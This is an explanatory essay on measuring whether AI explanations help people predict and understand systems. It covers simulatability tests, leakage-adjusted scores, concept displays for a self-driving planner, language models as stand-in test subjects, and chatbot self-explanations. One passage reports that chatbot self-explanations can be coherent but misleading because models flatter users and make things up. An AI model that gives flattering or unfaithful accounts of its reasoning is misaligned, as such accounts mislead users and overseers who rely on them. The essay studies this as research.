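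Simulatability avoids this by measuring how well a person, or a model standing in for one, can predict a system's outputs. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed showing people a case and its explanation and asking them to predict the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many kinds of explanation make this trivial. One popular method, LIME, estimates how much each word or feature pushed the model towards its answer, but also reports the probability the model gave that answer, so people can predict the output by reading the number. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them.

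### Predicting new cases

Hase and Bansal designed two tests to prevent this. In forward simulation, a person studies 16 cases with the model's answers and then predicts its answers to 16 or 32 new ones. The person then studies the same 16 cases again, now with explanations, and repeats the predictions. The new cases never come with explanations.

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a case, the model's answer and a slightly edited version of the case, then predicts the model's answer to the edited version. In a second round, the person also sees an explanation of the original answer. In one study, the model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and one explanation method gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative.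 Repeating the explanation doesn't help a person predict that rating, because the explanation covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet".

People can also predict a good model without understanding it, by working out the right answers themselves. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so a person who ignored the model and judged the reviews could have matched it about as often. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, which lowers this strategy's accuracy at predicting the model to 50%. They also made sure that about half of the edits changed the model's answer.

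The researchers attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations because nothing else was new. But in forward simulation, people also studied the 16 cases a second time, and in both tests they had already attempted the questions once. Their scores could have risen with practice or fallen with tiredness. A comparison group that repeated both rounds without explanations would show how much these effects changed the scores. Even without adjusting for them, few of the five methods clearly helped.

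### Adjusting the score for leakage

Hase and colleagues instead kept the explanation visible and corrected for whether it gave away the answer. They studied models that answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life and models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They estimate that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in the first task and 97% in the second. They don't consider this a fault, since a good reason for an answer tends to reveal it. They wanted to know whether the explanation also helps in some other way.

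In their method, a simulator (usually a language model) predicts each answer three times: from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it can get the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain for each item is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the gain within each group and then takes the plain average of the two groups:

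LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking items + average gain for non-leaking items).

Suppose several people predict a model's answers to 100 questions. The explanations leak the answer to 80 of the questions, and on those they raise the share of correct predictions by 0.30. On the other 20, they raise it by only 0.02. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244, while the adjusted gain is (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16.

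The adjustment stops the larger group from dominating the score, but 0.15 of the 0.16 still comes from explanations that gave away the answer. The two separate gains are more informative than their average because they show that these explanations hardly helped anyone who couldn't read the answer directly from them.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the multiple-choice questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of answers when given explanations from one of the models and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. After adjustment, the human explanations had a gain of 14.7 percentage points, and the model's had a gain of −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

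*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) points out that the score becomes unreliable when nearly every explanation leaks. If 99 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.30, the one that doesn't leak counts for half of the score. With a single simulator, its gain can only be 1, 0 or −1, so the adjusted score is 0.65, 0.15 or −0.35. If all 100 leak, the score is undefined.

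Whether an explanation counts as leaking the answer also depends on who does the simulating. Three of the researchers acted as the simulator for 600 items, and they could get the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the language model had classed as non-leaking.

Hase and colleagues also had online workers rate the explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People seem to prefer explanations that tell them the answer, which is another reason to distrust ratings as a measure of understanding.

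### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi and colleagues let the learner see explanations while studying but not during the test. They compare this to a university applicant who studies past applications and the committee's decisions, and might also read the committee's reasons. If the reasons are informative, the applicant should get better at predicting decisions on new applications, which have no reasons yet. A reason such as "we received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it doesn't explain how the committee chooses.

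In their terms, the committee is the teacher and the applicant is the student. They measure the value of explanations by how much more accurately the student predicts the teacher after learning with them than after learning without them. In most of their experiments, both teacher and student were language models. The teacher judged whether film reviews were positive, and the explanations highlighted a tenth of the words in each review.

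To check that nobody could cheat the test, they included a trivial explanation, which highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the next tenth of a negative one. With such highlighting on the test reviews, a student could get every answer right without reading a word. With the highlighting withheld, it was worse than useless. After learning from 1,000 reviews, one type of student predicted the teacher with the following accuracy:

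| Explanations seen while learning | Accuracy without them at the test |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random words | 90.6% |
| Trivial code for the answer | 82.8% |
| Words the teacher gave most weight | 93.9% |

The same design is harder to use with people, who can't study a thousand examples. Pruthi and colleagues tried it with 30 online workers, ten for each of three kinds of explanation, and found no significant differences.

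For a driver, the equivalent is to practise with the concept screen on and take the test with it off. This measures what the driver has learned, not how much the screen helps while it is on. Similarly, someone who reaches an unfamiliar address with a satnav may not have learned the way. The driver's own understanding matters because the screen could be wrong or its warning could come too late to read, though a driver whose screen always works may not need that understanding.

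### Changing the place, the explanation and the timing

Withholding the explanation during the test achieves little if the test reuses situations from the lesson, because a participant who has watched the car stop at a particular corner can remember that it stops there. Testing at new places rules this out. In a counterfactual test at the same corner, only the cone is removed, so a changed prediction shows that the participant thinks the cone matters.

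A control group that reads a specific but false explanation shows whether the content of an explanation matters or only the fact that it gives another cause. The CW-Net survey had no such group.

Asking people what they believe before they see the explanation would show who gave up a belief and who never held it, but the question may itself prompt them to reconsider. Researchers can measure that effect by asking only a random half of each group, then comparing how well the two halves do later.

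Testing people after a delay can separate lasting knowledge from a fresh memory of the wording. If old beliefs stay in memory and compete with the correction, the correction should influence answers most just after the person reads it. Success on new cases a week later is therefore stronger evidence of understanding than success after a minute. Failure a week later is harder to interpret, because the person may have understood and then forgotten.

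### Asking during the drive

Another weakness of interviews after a drive is that people may reconstruct what they thought once they know how things turned out. Researchers who study pilots and drivers avoid this problem by interrupting the task. In the best-known version, Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the simulator freezes at an unpredictable moment and the displays go blank. The operator then answers questions about what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next, and the researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

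A test of CW-Net should ask drivers to predict what the planner will do, such as whether it will slow down for the cyclist ahead. To answer, a driver has to work out what a low "close to cyclist" score means for the next few seconds. If asked only which concept was active, the driver could repeat what the screen showed a second earlier. Frequent questions about cyclists would teach drivers to watch for cyclists, so the researchers should mix in questions about other things.

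Researchers can also skip the questions and record when a driver takes over. This is the closest measure to what matters for safety, and a driver can't pass by repeating the explanation on the screen. But a driver who has only become nervous will take over early everywhere. Suppose a simulator drive contains ten events in which the car will fail to respond to an obstacle and ten in which it will brake by itself. A driver who takes over in all twenty handles every dangerous event but hasn't learned to tell the two kinds apart. One who takes over in nine of the dangerous events and two of the safe ones has learned much of the difference. The AAA Foundation's study of cruise control included a safe event for comparison. The CW-Net cyclist test did not, so the driver's extra care there could have been general caution.

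### Right predictions for the wrong reason

A prediction test can't detect a wrong belief that leads to right predictions, such as the safety driver's belief that the planner had seen the cyclist. Similarly, if the planner's phantom vehicles happened to appear only at roadworks, a person who falsely explained the stops by the cones could predict every one.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they want to do. Prediction tests measure usefulness. A persuasive explanation that helps people predict familiar cases can still describe the model inaccurately, and the error will matter when circumstances change.

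Researchers therefore still have to ask about causes, but with questions that people can't answer by quoting the explanation. Participants can answer "Why did the car stop?" by repeating what they were told. If they are asked "What one thing would you remove from this scene to make the car drive on?", they have to connect the concept to something on the road. In the cyclist's case, researchers could ask whether the car would still have stopped with its emergency brake disabled. The answers are useful only if the researchers have run the same tests on the system.

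### Language models in place of people

Each of these additions requires more participants, so researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to compare methods of producing concept-based explanations for text classifiers. The stand-in, GPT-4o-mini, first received a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered most for each class. It then received texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicted the classifier's answers to new texts without explanations, because explanations would have revealed those answers.

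The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier and explanation for about $7. Scores from different combinations aren't comparable, so they treated each combination as a vote on which method was better and counted the pairwise wins. Non-negative matrix factorisation won overall. It breaks the classifier's internal activity into parts that add together and never cancel out.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a simulator can do well in this test while barely using the explanations. The paper, by a team that included two of the same researchers, repeated the design with four other simulators and compared concepts with highlighted words and written justifications. The classifier had got half of the test texts right and half wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. Yet simulators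 scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts are apparently hard for both the simulator and the classifier.

Explanations made little difference to these scores. Concepts typically added one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators, and the fourth did worse with explanations than without. In one test on short biographies, two methods had the same average score, 0.712, although their main concepts for "dentist" were very different. One consisted of words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The other consisted of "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as evidence against the class.

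With film reviews, the simulators mostly judged the sentiment of the review instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, all four matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier only about half the time. People make a similar mistake when they assume an AI will decide as they would.

To prevent this, ConSim also tested versions in which names such as "surgeon" became "Class_1", so that the simulator had to learn what each class meant. The 2026 study found that this creates a new leak. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method whose only concept was the name of the predicted class, which in effect told the simulator that Class_1 means "surgeon". The dummy reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the class names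 were visible, the dummy gained only 0.002.

The simulators had no explanations during the test, but an explanation can pass on a key to the answers while the student is still learning, so withholding it during the test isn't always enough. The researchers recommend including a dummy of this kind in every comparison, using several simulators and choosing tasks that the simulators can't already solve. They tested only fairly small models (up to 15 billion parameters) without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

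A more direct check is to compare language models with people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) did this with 14 models that accept pictures as well as text. Kenny also led the CW-Net study. The researchers adapted five published human studies, on subjects such as teaching people a rule, persuading them to see a film and helping doctors improve a diabetes classifier. For each study, they checked whether the models put the conditions in the same order as people had.

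The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one, averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for the worst model to 0.88 for the best. These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the studies had only three conditions to rank. Three items have six possible orders, and a random one scores 0.5 or more half the time. The teaching study gives firmer support. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, when guessing would produce two or three matches. However, the people had learned about blood alcohol, while the models had learned an invented rule because the real formula was probably in their training data.

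Kenny and colleagues explain when a model's ranking can be trusted even if its scores are wrong. Let μ_i and μ_j be people's average results with explanations i and j, and let ε_i and ε_j be the model's errors in reproducing them. The model is certain to keep the right order if

|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|.

A model's errors can be large and still leave two explanations in the right order, if the errors are about the same for both. Suppose people score 0.60 after a true explanation and 0.55 after a false one. A model that overestimates both scores by 0.20 predicts 0.80 and 0.75, which keeps the order. If it overestimates the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.20, it predicts 0.70 and 0.75, which reverses the order.

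Kenny and colleagues found that language models standing in for people were better at reproducing large differences between conditions, and they expect the most reliable rankings when the explanations differ in kind. A true concept label and a false one differ by only a few words, so language models may be least dependable for the comparison that matters most to mental model alignment. They also lack the beliefs a person forms by watching the system, such as that a cone made the car stop. Pruthi and colleagues count people's preconceptions as a drawback of using human students, but here the explanation is supposed to change those preconceptions.

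Simulators are more useful for pilot studies. If several capable simulators can't predict the car's behavior any better with CW-Net's labels than without them, the labels may not contain enough information to help anyone. Kenny and colleagues also recommend using simulators to complement human studies, not replace them.

### A test for the traffic cone

The following experiment is hypothetical. Suppose engineers have established in simulation that the planner mistakes large waste containers at the roadside for stopped vehicles, and that it ignores cones. Participants watch videos in which the car stops several times, always beside both a cone and a container and always near a side road. The car's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which of them matters. Participants fall at random into four groups:

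- The first group gets no explanation.
- The second reads a placebo, that the car learned to drive from human experts.
- The third sees the true concept, "approaching stopped vehicle".
- The fourth sees a false concept, "approaching junction".

The screen then goes off, and all participants predict what the car will do at new sites with no junction or real stopped vehicle. A quarter of the sites have only a cone, a quarter have only a container, a quarter have both, and a quarter have neither. Each participant's predictions depend on what they believe.

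| Belief | Cone only | Container only | Both | Neither | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cone stops the car | Stop | Drive on | Stop | Drive on | 2 of 4 |
| Something else does, but not the container | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | 2 of 4 |
| The car takes the container for a vehicle | Drive on | Stop | Stop | Drive on | 4 of 4 |

Participants who still blame the cone and participants who have only stopped blaming it both get half of the answers right. A single accuracy score would not distinguish them, so the researchers have to look at each kind of site separately. Someone who accepts the true concept but thinks the car mistakes cones for vehicles will answer as in the first row.

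Predictions at sites with only a cone show whether people have given up the old belief. Suppose 30% of these predictions are correct in the first two groups, and 60% are correct in both the true-concept and false-concept groups. People in the latter two groups would then have stopped treating the cone as the cause and accepted the cause they were given, whether or not it was true. This would be mere uptake, but it could still count as a success in an agreement survey like the one for CW-Net.

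Sites with only a container test whether people have replaced the old belief with a better one. If 25% of predictions there are correct in every group, no one has learned from the true label what the car reacts to. If 70% are correct in the true-concept group and 25% in the others, that would show understanding, because participants have connected "stopped vehicle" to an object on the road that could be mistaken for one and applied the idea in a place they had never seen. Sites with neither object help rule out a false impression of understanding, because a participant who simply predicts more stops everywhere will get those wrong.

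The two remaining comparisons settle questions that the CW-Net survey left open. If the placebo group blames the cone more than the group with no explanation does, the placebo isn't neutral. If the false-concept group blames the cone less than the placebo group does, naming any specific cause is enough to weaken the old belief.

Before showing any explanation, the researchers would ask half of each group what made the car stop. They would test everyone again a week later at different sites. At the end, participants would see a scene with several objects and choose which one to remove so that the car would drive on. A container on a wide road could reveal whether someone has been predicting stops at containers for an unrelated reason, such as a belief that the car avoids narrow roads.

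The experiment would need far more people than the ten per group in Pruthi and colleagues' study. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 63 people per group, or 252 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups.

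## Do people who see concepts predict the system better?

For the *Nature* article, Kenny and colleagues added two online studies that tested prediction instead of agreement. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. According to the Czech news article *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* on Centrum.cz, experts and lay people watched recordings of the car and received varying amounts of information about its concepts.

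People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and MIT News calls the improvement significant, but none of these accounts gives its size. If the researchers divided the 99 people into two equal groups, they had an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. A smaller true effect could still have reached significance by luck, but the study would then have overestimated it. Nine experts are too few to show whether people who know the technology benefit less than people who don't, because comparing nine people with 30 reliably detects only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

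### Who was driving?

The online studies used the recordings from Las Vegas. The Rundown notes that a person was driving in the recordings for the 99-person study, so CW-Net's concept scores described paths that the planner would have chosen but the car did not follow. Tomov writes that the team deployed CW-Net on an autonomous vehicle there "with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat", which could easily give the impression that the car was driving itself.

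The right answer to a question about what the car will do next could therefore be either what the human driver did or what the planner would have done. This choice can greatly affect participants' scores. Suppose participants watch 100 clips. In 90 of them the planner would have done the same as the driver, and in the other ten it would have braked for a phantom vehicle while the driver carried on. The table shows the scores of two imaginary participants.

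| Participant | Scored against the human driver | Scored against the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows exactly what the planner would do | 90 | 100 |
| Ignores the screen and predicts sensible human driving | 100 | 90 |

If the researchers scored answers against the car's recorded movements, the participant who had learned nothing about the planner would do better. A benefit from the concepts would then show that they help people anticipate a human driver. This would still have some bearing on the planner, which learned from human driving and would usually do what a human would. When there really is a stopped vehicle ahead, "approaching stopped vehicle" is a good clue that either one will slow down. But the result would be poor evidence that concepts help people foresee the planner's mistakes, because the recordings would not contain those mistakes.

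Scoring predictions against the planner's chosen path would be a much better test of MIT News's claim that participants could better predict how an autonomous vehicle will behave. It would still leave out what happens only when the planner is in control. With a person driving, for example, the car can't get stuck near parked vehicles as it did on the test track, because the planner's next decision starts from wherever the person has driven the car. The test would also leave out the emergency brake that stopped the car in the cyclist test, so a participant could correctly predict a path towards a cyclist and still be wrong about whether the car would stop.

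### A reason or a forecast?

Speed and steering are a stricter comparison than the placebo sentence in the 2024 survey because they change from moment to moment and help with prediction. For example, a car that is already slowing down is likely to keep slowing. If concepts help more than speed and steering do, the benefit can't come merely from having something relevant to look at.

However, the two displays may refer to different moments. Speed and steering describe what the car is doing now. The concept scores belong to the path the planner has chosen, so they can contain information about the car's planned movements over the next few seconds. Some concepts name the manoeuvre, like the steering ones in the parked-car episode. If the online studies used a similar list, participants asked where the planner was heading could read the answer off the screen when "left" had a high score.

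This is a weaker form of the label leakage in the agreement survey. Participants had to turn the label into a prediction, but for many labels they could do this without knowing anything about the planner. The comparison with speed and steering readings doesn't remove the problem, because those readings don't show a manoeuvre before it begins. A third group could have seen only a forecast, such as "about to slow down", without a reason. If that group had predicted as well as the people who saw concepts, the benefit would have come from early notice of the plan, but if the concept group had done better, the reasons would have helped too.

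A safety driver who knows two seconds sooner that the car is about to brake can check the mirror, even without understanding why it is braking. This benefit supports MIT News's claim that concepts improve situational awareness, which depends on what the driver can see at the time. It is weaker support for the claim that concepts correct misconceptions, because a corrected belief should still help when the screen is off. According to the accounts of the studies, participants could see the concepts while they judged what the car would do.

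Giving people different amounts of concept information could help to separate these possibilities if the versions differ in the kinds of concepts they show. Suppose one version shows only the manoeuvre concepts and another adds "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". If people predicted better with the second version, that would suggest they were using what the car had detected on the road as well as the manoeuvre displayed. Showing more concepts of the same kind would not separate the possibilities, since a longer list is also more likely to contain the answer.

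### Surprising and ordinary events

Explanations are most useful when the car does something its driver doesn't expect. The Rundown reports that the improvement in the 99-person study extended to surprising events, and Centrum.cz reports that the benefit was largest where the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

Seeing concepts should help most with surprising events, but the same pattern would arise if the display simply gave away answers. Suppose that people without the display correctly predict 90% of ordinary events and 40% of surprising ones, and that the display reveals the answer to half of the questions they would have got wrong. Their score rises by 5 percentage points on ordinary events and by 30 on surprising ones. The second gain is larger only because there were more mistakes to fix, so this pattern doesn't show whether people understood the planner.

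In the study by Yang and colleagues, saliency maps helped people where the AI was wrong but slightly hurt them where it was right. A concept display could likewise mislead people during ordinary events, for instance by showing a phantom vehicle when the planner is about to drive on normally. These errors matter because ordinary events vastly outnumber surprising ones on most journeys. If a display prevents nine missed stops in ten surprising events but causes false alarms in 5% of 1,000 ordinary ones, the driver gets 50 false alarms for nine useful warnings. Neither the average improvement across all events nor the improvement on surprising events alone would show this tradeoff.

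A surprise can also mean something different when a person is driving. On the test track, it meant that the planner had done something odd. In a recording of manual driving, the car might surprise viewers because the driver reacted to something the camera barely showed. Concepts could help there too, by pointing out a cyclist or a stopped vehicle that viewers had missed, but they would be improving viewers' understanding of the road, not of the planner.

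The Rundown notes that the studies don't establish whether CW-Net reduces crashes, and that the researchers' project page calls it a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. The project page also warns that a production display must avoid distracting the driver. The online study couldn't measure distraction because its participants only had to watch and answer questions.

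### When understanding improves and performance doesn't

Research on other systems gives reasons to treat understanding, prediction and performance as separate. In 2025, Jack Furby and colleagues at Cardiff University published *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, which they describe as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in collaborative tasks. Earlier work had shown that correcting a model's wrong concept scores makes its final answers more accurate, but those corrections came from the dataset's labels. Furby's team wanted to know whether the advantage holds when people work with the model.

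People found the concept models easier to interpret than ordinary networks, and alignment between people and machine increased, but accuracy on the task did not increase significantly. Two parties can agree more often without either being right more often. For example, a person who is right 80% of the time and adopts every answer of a model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with it perfectly but is still right only 80% of the time. To do better than the model, the person has to recognise which of its answers to reject.

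Furby and colleagues also found that people needed several interactions to understand how the model reached its decisions. This is consistent with the cyclist test, where the safety driver became more careful over repeated runs, and it suggests that tests with a few short clips may underestimate how much people can eventually learn from concepts. Furby and colleagues found too that the benefit could be undermined when the model and the person decide in different ways. A planner that finds a "stopped vehicle" on an empty road is an example of such a mismatch.

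*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020) separates understanding from prediction more sharply. In the study, 124 people in four groups watched an AI play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps of the game, another saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each possible action, broken down by type, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

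Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher on a measure of their mental models than those who saw neither. Yet in some situations, they predicted the AI's next action worse than every other group. Using both explanations also took a lot of mental effort. So a person can describe how a system works better and still be worse at predicting what it will do at a particular moment. Measuring only one of these abilities would have hidden the difference. The explanations weren't concept-based, and the study used a game. Drivers have less time to think than players do, so the mental effort is, if anything, more worrying for them.

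### How many concepts can a person use?

Effort is also a concern when the list of concepts is long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) examined how many concepts people can handle in an explanation of an image classifier, and found a practical limit of 32 or fewer. Some methods at the time used hundreds or even thousands.

CW-Net's eight concepts in the parked-car episode are well within that limit. But the limit of 32 is for people looking at still pictures, and a driver has to read changing percentages while watching traffic, so the limit in a car is probably much lower. A short list can also leave out a relevant concept, as it did in that episode, where CW-Net had no concept for the pick-up zone.

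Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the categories they were meant to explain. Similarly, in CW-Net's 2024 results, the network matched the planner better than it recognised concepts. Keeping only the concepts that the classifier recognises well would help on both counts. But it would also have removed "close to cyclist", and the team got its most valuable warning from that concept's poor score.

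The closest predecessor of the CW-Net studies is the user study of PW-Net, a 2023 method that explains a decision by comparing it with past cases. Kenny, Tucker and Shah found that people who saw these cases calibrated their trust better and did better at the study's task than people who saw standard explanations or none. This makes it more plausible that the later improvement in prediction with CW-Net is real, although the PW-Net study came from the same line of research and used a simulated system. It doesn't show that named concepts are the best form of explanation, and a driver could not study a past case in the seconds before a stop.

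| Study | Explanation | Measure | Visible at the test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-Net, 9 experts and 30 non-experts | Varying amounts of concept information | Predicting the car's behaviour | Apparently | Improved |
| CW-Net, 99 people | Concepts, compared with speed and steering | Prediction and situational awareness | Apparently | Improved, including in surprising events |
| Furby and colleagues | Concept bottleneck | Alignment with the model; task accuracy | Yes | Alignment rose; accuracy did not rise significantly |
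| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Lists of concepts of different lengths | How many concepts people can use | Yes | 32 at most |

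## Do explanations correct beliefs about language models?

CW-Net uses a short, fixed list of concepts. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take in and produce any text, so nobody can list in advance all the concepts that might affect its answers. Users also rarely see concept scores; they ask the chatbot why it gave an answer, and it writes an explanation in ordinary sentences.

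In CW-Net's main variant, the path depends on the concept scores, but a chatbot's self-explanation is more output from the same program, and its design doesn't guarantee that the reasons it lists produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, warns that they can be coherent but misleading because language models tend to flatter users, make things up and reproduce biases.

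### What people believe about chatbots

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone types in a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses their data, reports that 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer. The other 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Some chatbots search the web before answering, but they still compose the answer.

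Among regular users, 27% chose the right description and 44% chose the database, which was no better than everyone else. As with cruise control, using the system seems to teach people little about how it works. Self-explanations may not correct the database belief either. If a user asks why a chatbot gave an answer and it replies with a list of facts, the reply looks much like the result of a database search.

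People also misjudge what influences a model's output. Many newer models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and people may read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether readers can tell which steps affect later ones, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model continue from the altered text. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were deleted. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than half of the questions right.

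In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the sprint length made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the length in the original problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what came next. Someone who chose the sentence with the sprint length may still have followed the arithmetic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't tell which sentences influence the later text, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its final answer.

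### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers often judge self-explanations by their counterfactual simulatability. A person sees an answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question, as in Hase and Bansal's test with film reviews. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader should then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given the reader a wrong mental model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

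Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test on the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that depend on unstated facts. Each model explained its answers in two ways, by reasoning step by step before answering and by justifying the answer afterwards. They then changed each question in seven ways. For three of these, a language model wrote a follow-up question, and the other four each made a specific kind of edit.

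In the human part of the study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Most of the volunteers used language models often. The table shows how many of their predictions were right.

| Change to the question | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
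| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Reverse an assumption | Could Oscar statuettes replace bowling pins *if they had the same size, shape and weight*? | 36% | 40% |
| Add a fact | Is this animal a good pet, *given that it is a wild tiger*? | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a word | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (instead of a car)? | 76% | 80% |
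| Change a quantity | Do *some* (instead of all) birds fly? | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. It could also come from practice, because no comparison group answered twice without explanations. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This resembles the result for the new car owners, whose confidence grew faster than their knowledge.

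The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. But explanations sometimes led volunteers to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

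Hong and Roth also used language models as judges, and these appeared to benefit far more than the volunteers did. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge (GPT-3.5) and 15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer.

This rule makes a large difference. The weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Reading GPT-4's step-by-step explanations mainly made the judge more willing to guess. It guessed 57% of the time without explanations and 91% of the time with them, while the share of its guesses that were right rose only from 84% to 88%. Its overall accuracy, which counts declined questions as wrong, rose from 48% to 81%, a gain of 33 points. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would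 have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of only 16 points.

### Expecting the same answer again

Someone who doesn't know what a model will answer next may expect it to repeat its last answer. Hong and Roth found that their judges generally did this less often when given explanations. The drop was often largest when the model's original answer had been wrong. For example, when GPT-4 explained its answers after giving them and wrote the follow-up questions, the weaker judge predicted a repeat 3 points less often overall, but 30 points less often after a wrong answer. A possible reason is that the explanation of a wrong answer reveals the mistaken fact behind it, and the judge can see that the follow-up question doesn't depend on that fact.

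This pattern did not hold for every model. After reading Llama 3.3's justifications, the stronger judge was slightly more likely to expect the model to repeat a wrong answer for five of the seven kinds of question. Expecting a repeat was often correct, because the model's answer differed from the original on between 35% and 53% of follow-up questions, depending on how the question was changed.

Hong and Roth measured this tendency only in the language models acting as judges, so the result doesn't show that explanations stop people from expecting the same answer again. The judges' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on questions that both had answered.

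### Summaries and medical advice

Most requests to chatbots don't have yes-or-no answers, and people can't predict a paragraph word for word. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split each explanation into separate points and measured precision, the share of those points that appeared in the model's output for a new, related input. If the explanation is that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotes, and the model's summary of another article includes only the event, precision is 50%.

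The study compared news summaries with replies to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. When student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's output, precision was 81% to 89% for the summaries and 51% to 59% for the medical advice. In a larger test of three models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, precision was 66% to 93% for summaries and 46% to 66% for advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need knowledge. A summariser can use the same approach for very different articles, but a small detail can completely change medical advice. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the person mentions having just started a caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it.

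The instructions may also account for part of the gap. The researchers told the models to keep their explanations of summaries abstract and to base their medical explanations on details of the patient's question. "Include the key event" applies to almost any news summary, and most readers would expect it without being told. The study had no condition without explanations, so high precision doesn't show that readers learned anything. The low medical scores are more informative, because they mean that someone who trusted the explanation would expect a lot of advice the model didn't give. They are also less certain, because the software split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news.

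### Comparing stated reasons with real influences

A more direct test of a self-explanation is to change what it mentions and what it leaves out, and see which changes affect the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do this with concepts, such as the ages of two job applicants. They use one language model to find the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then ask the model under test each version many times, because its answers vary.

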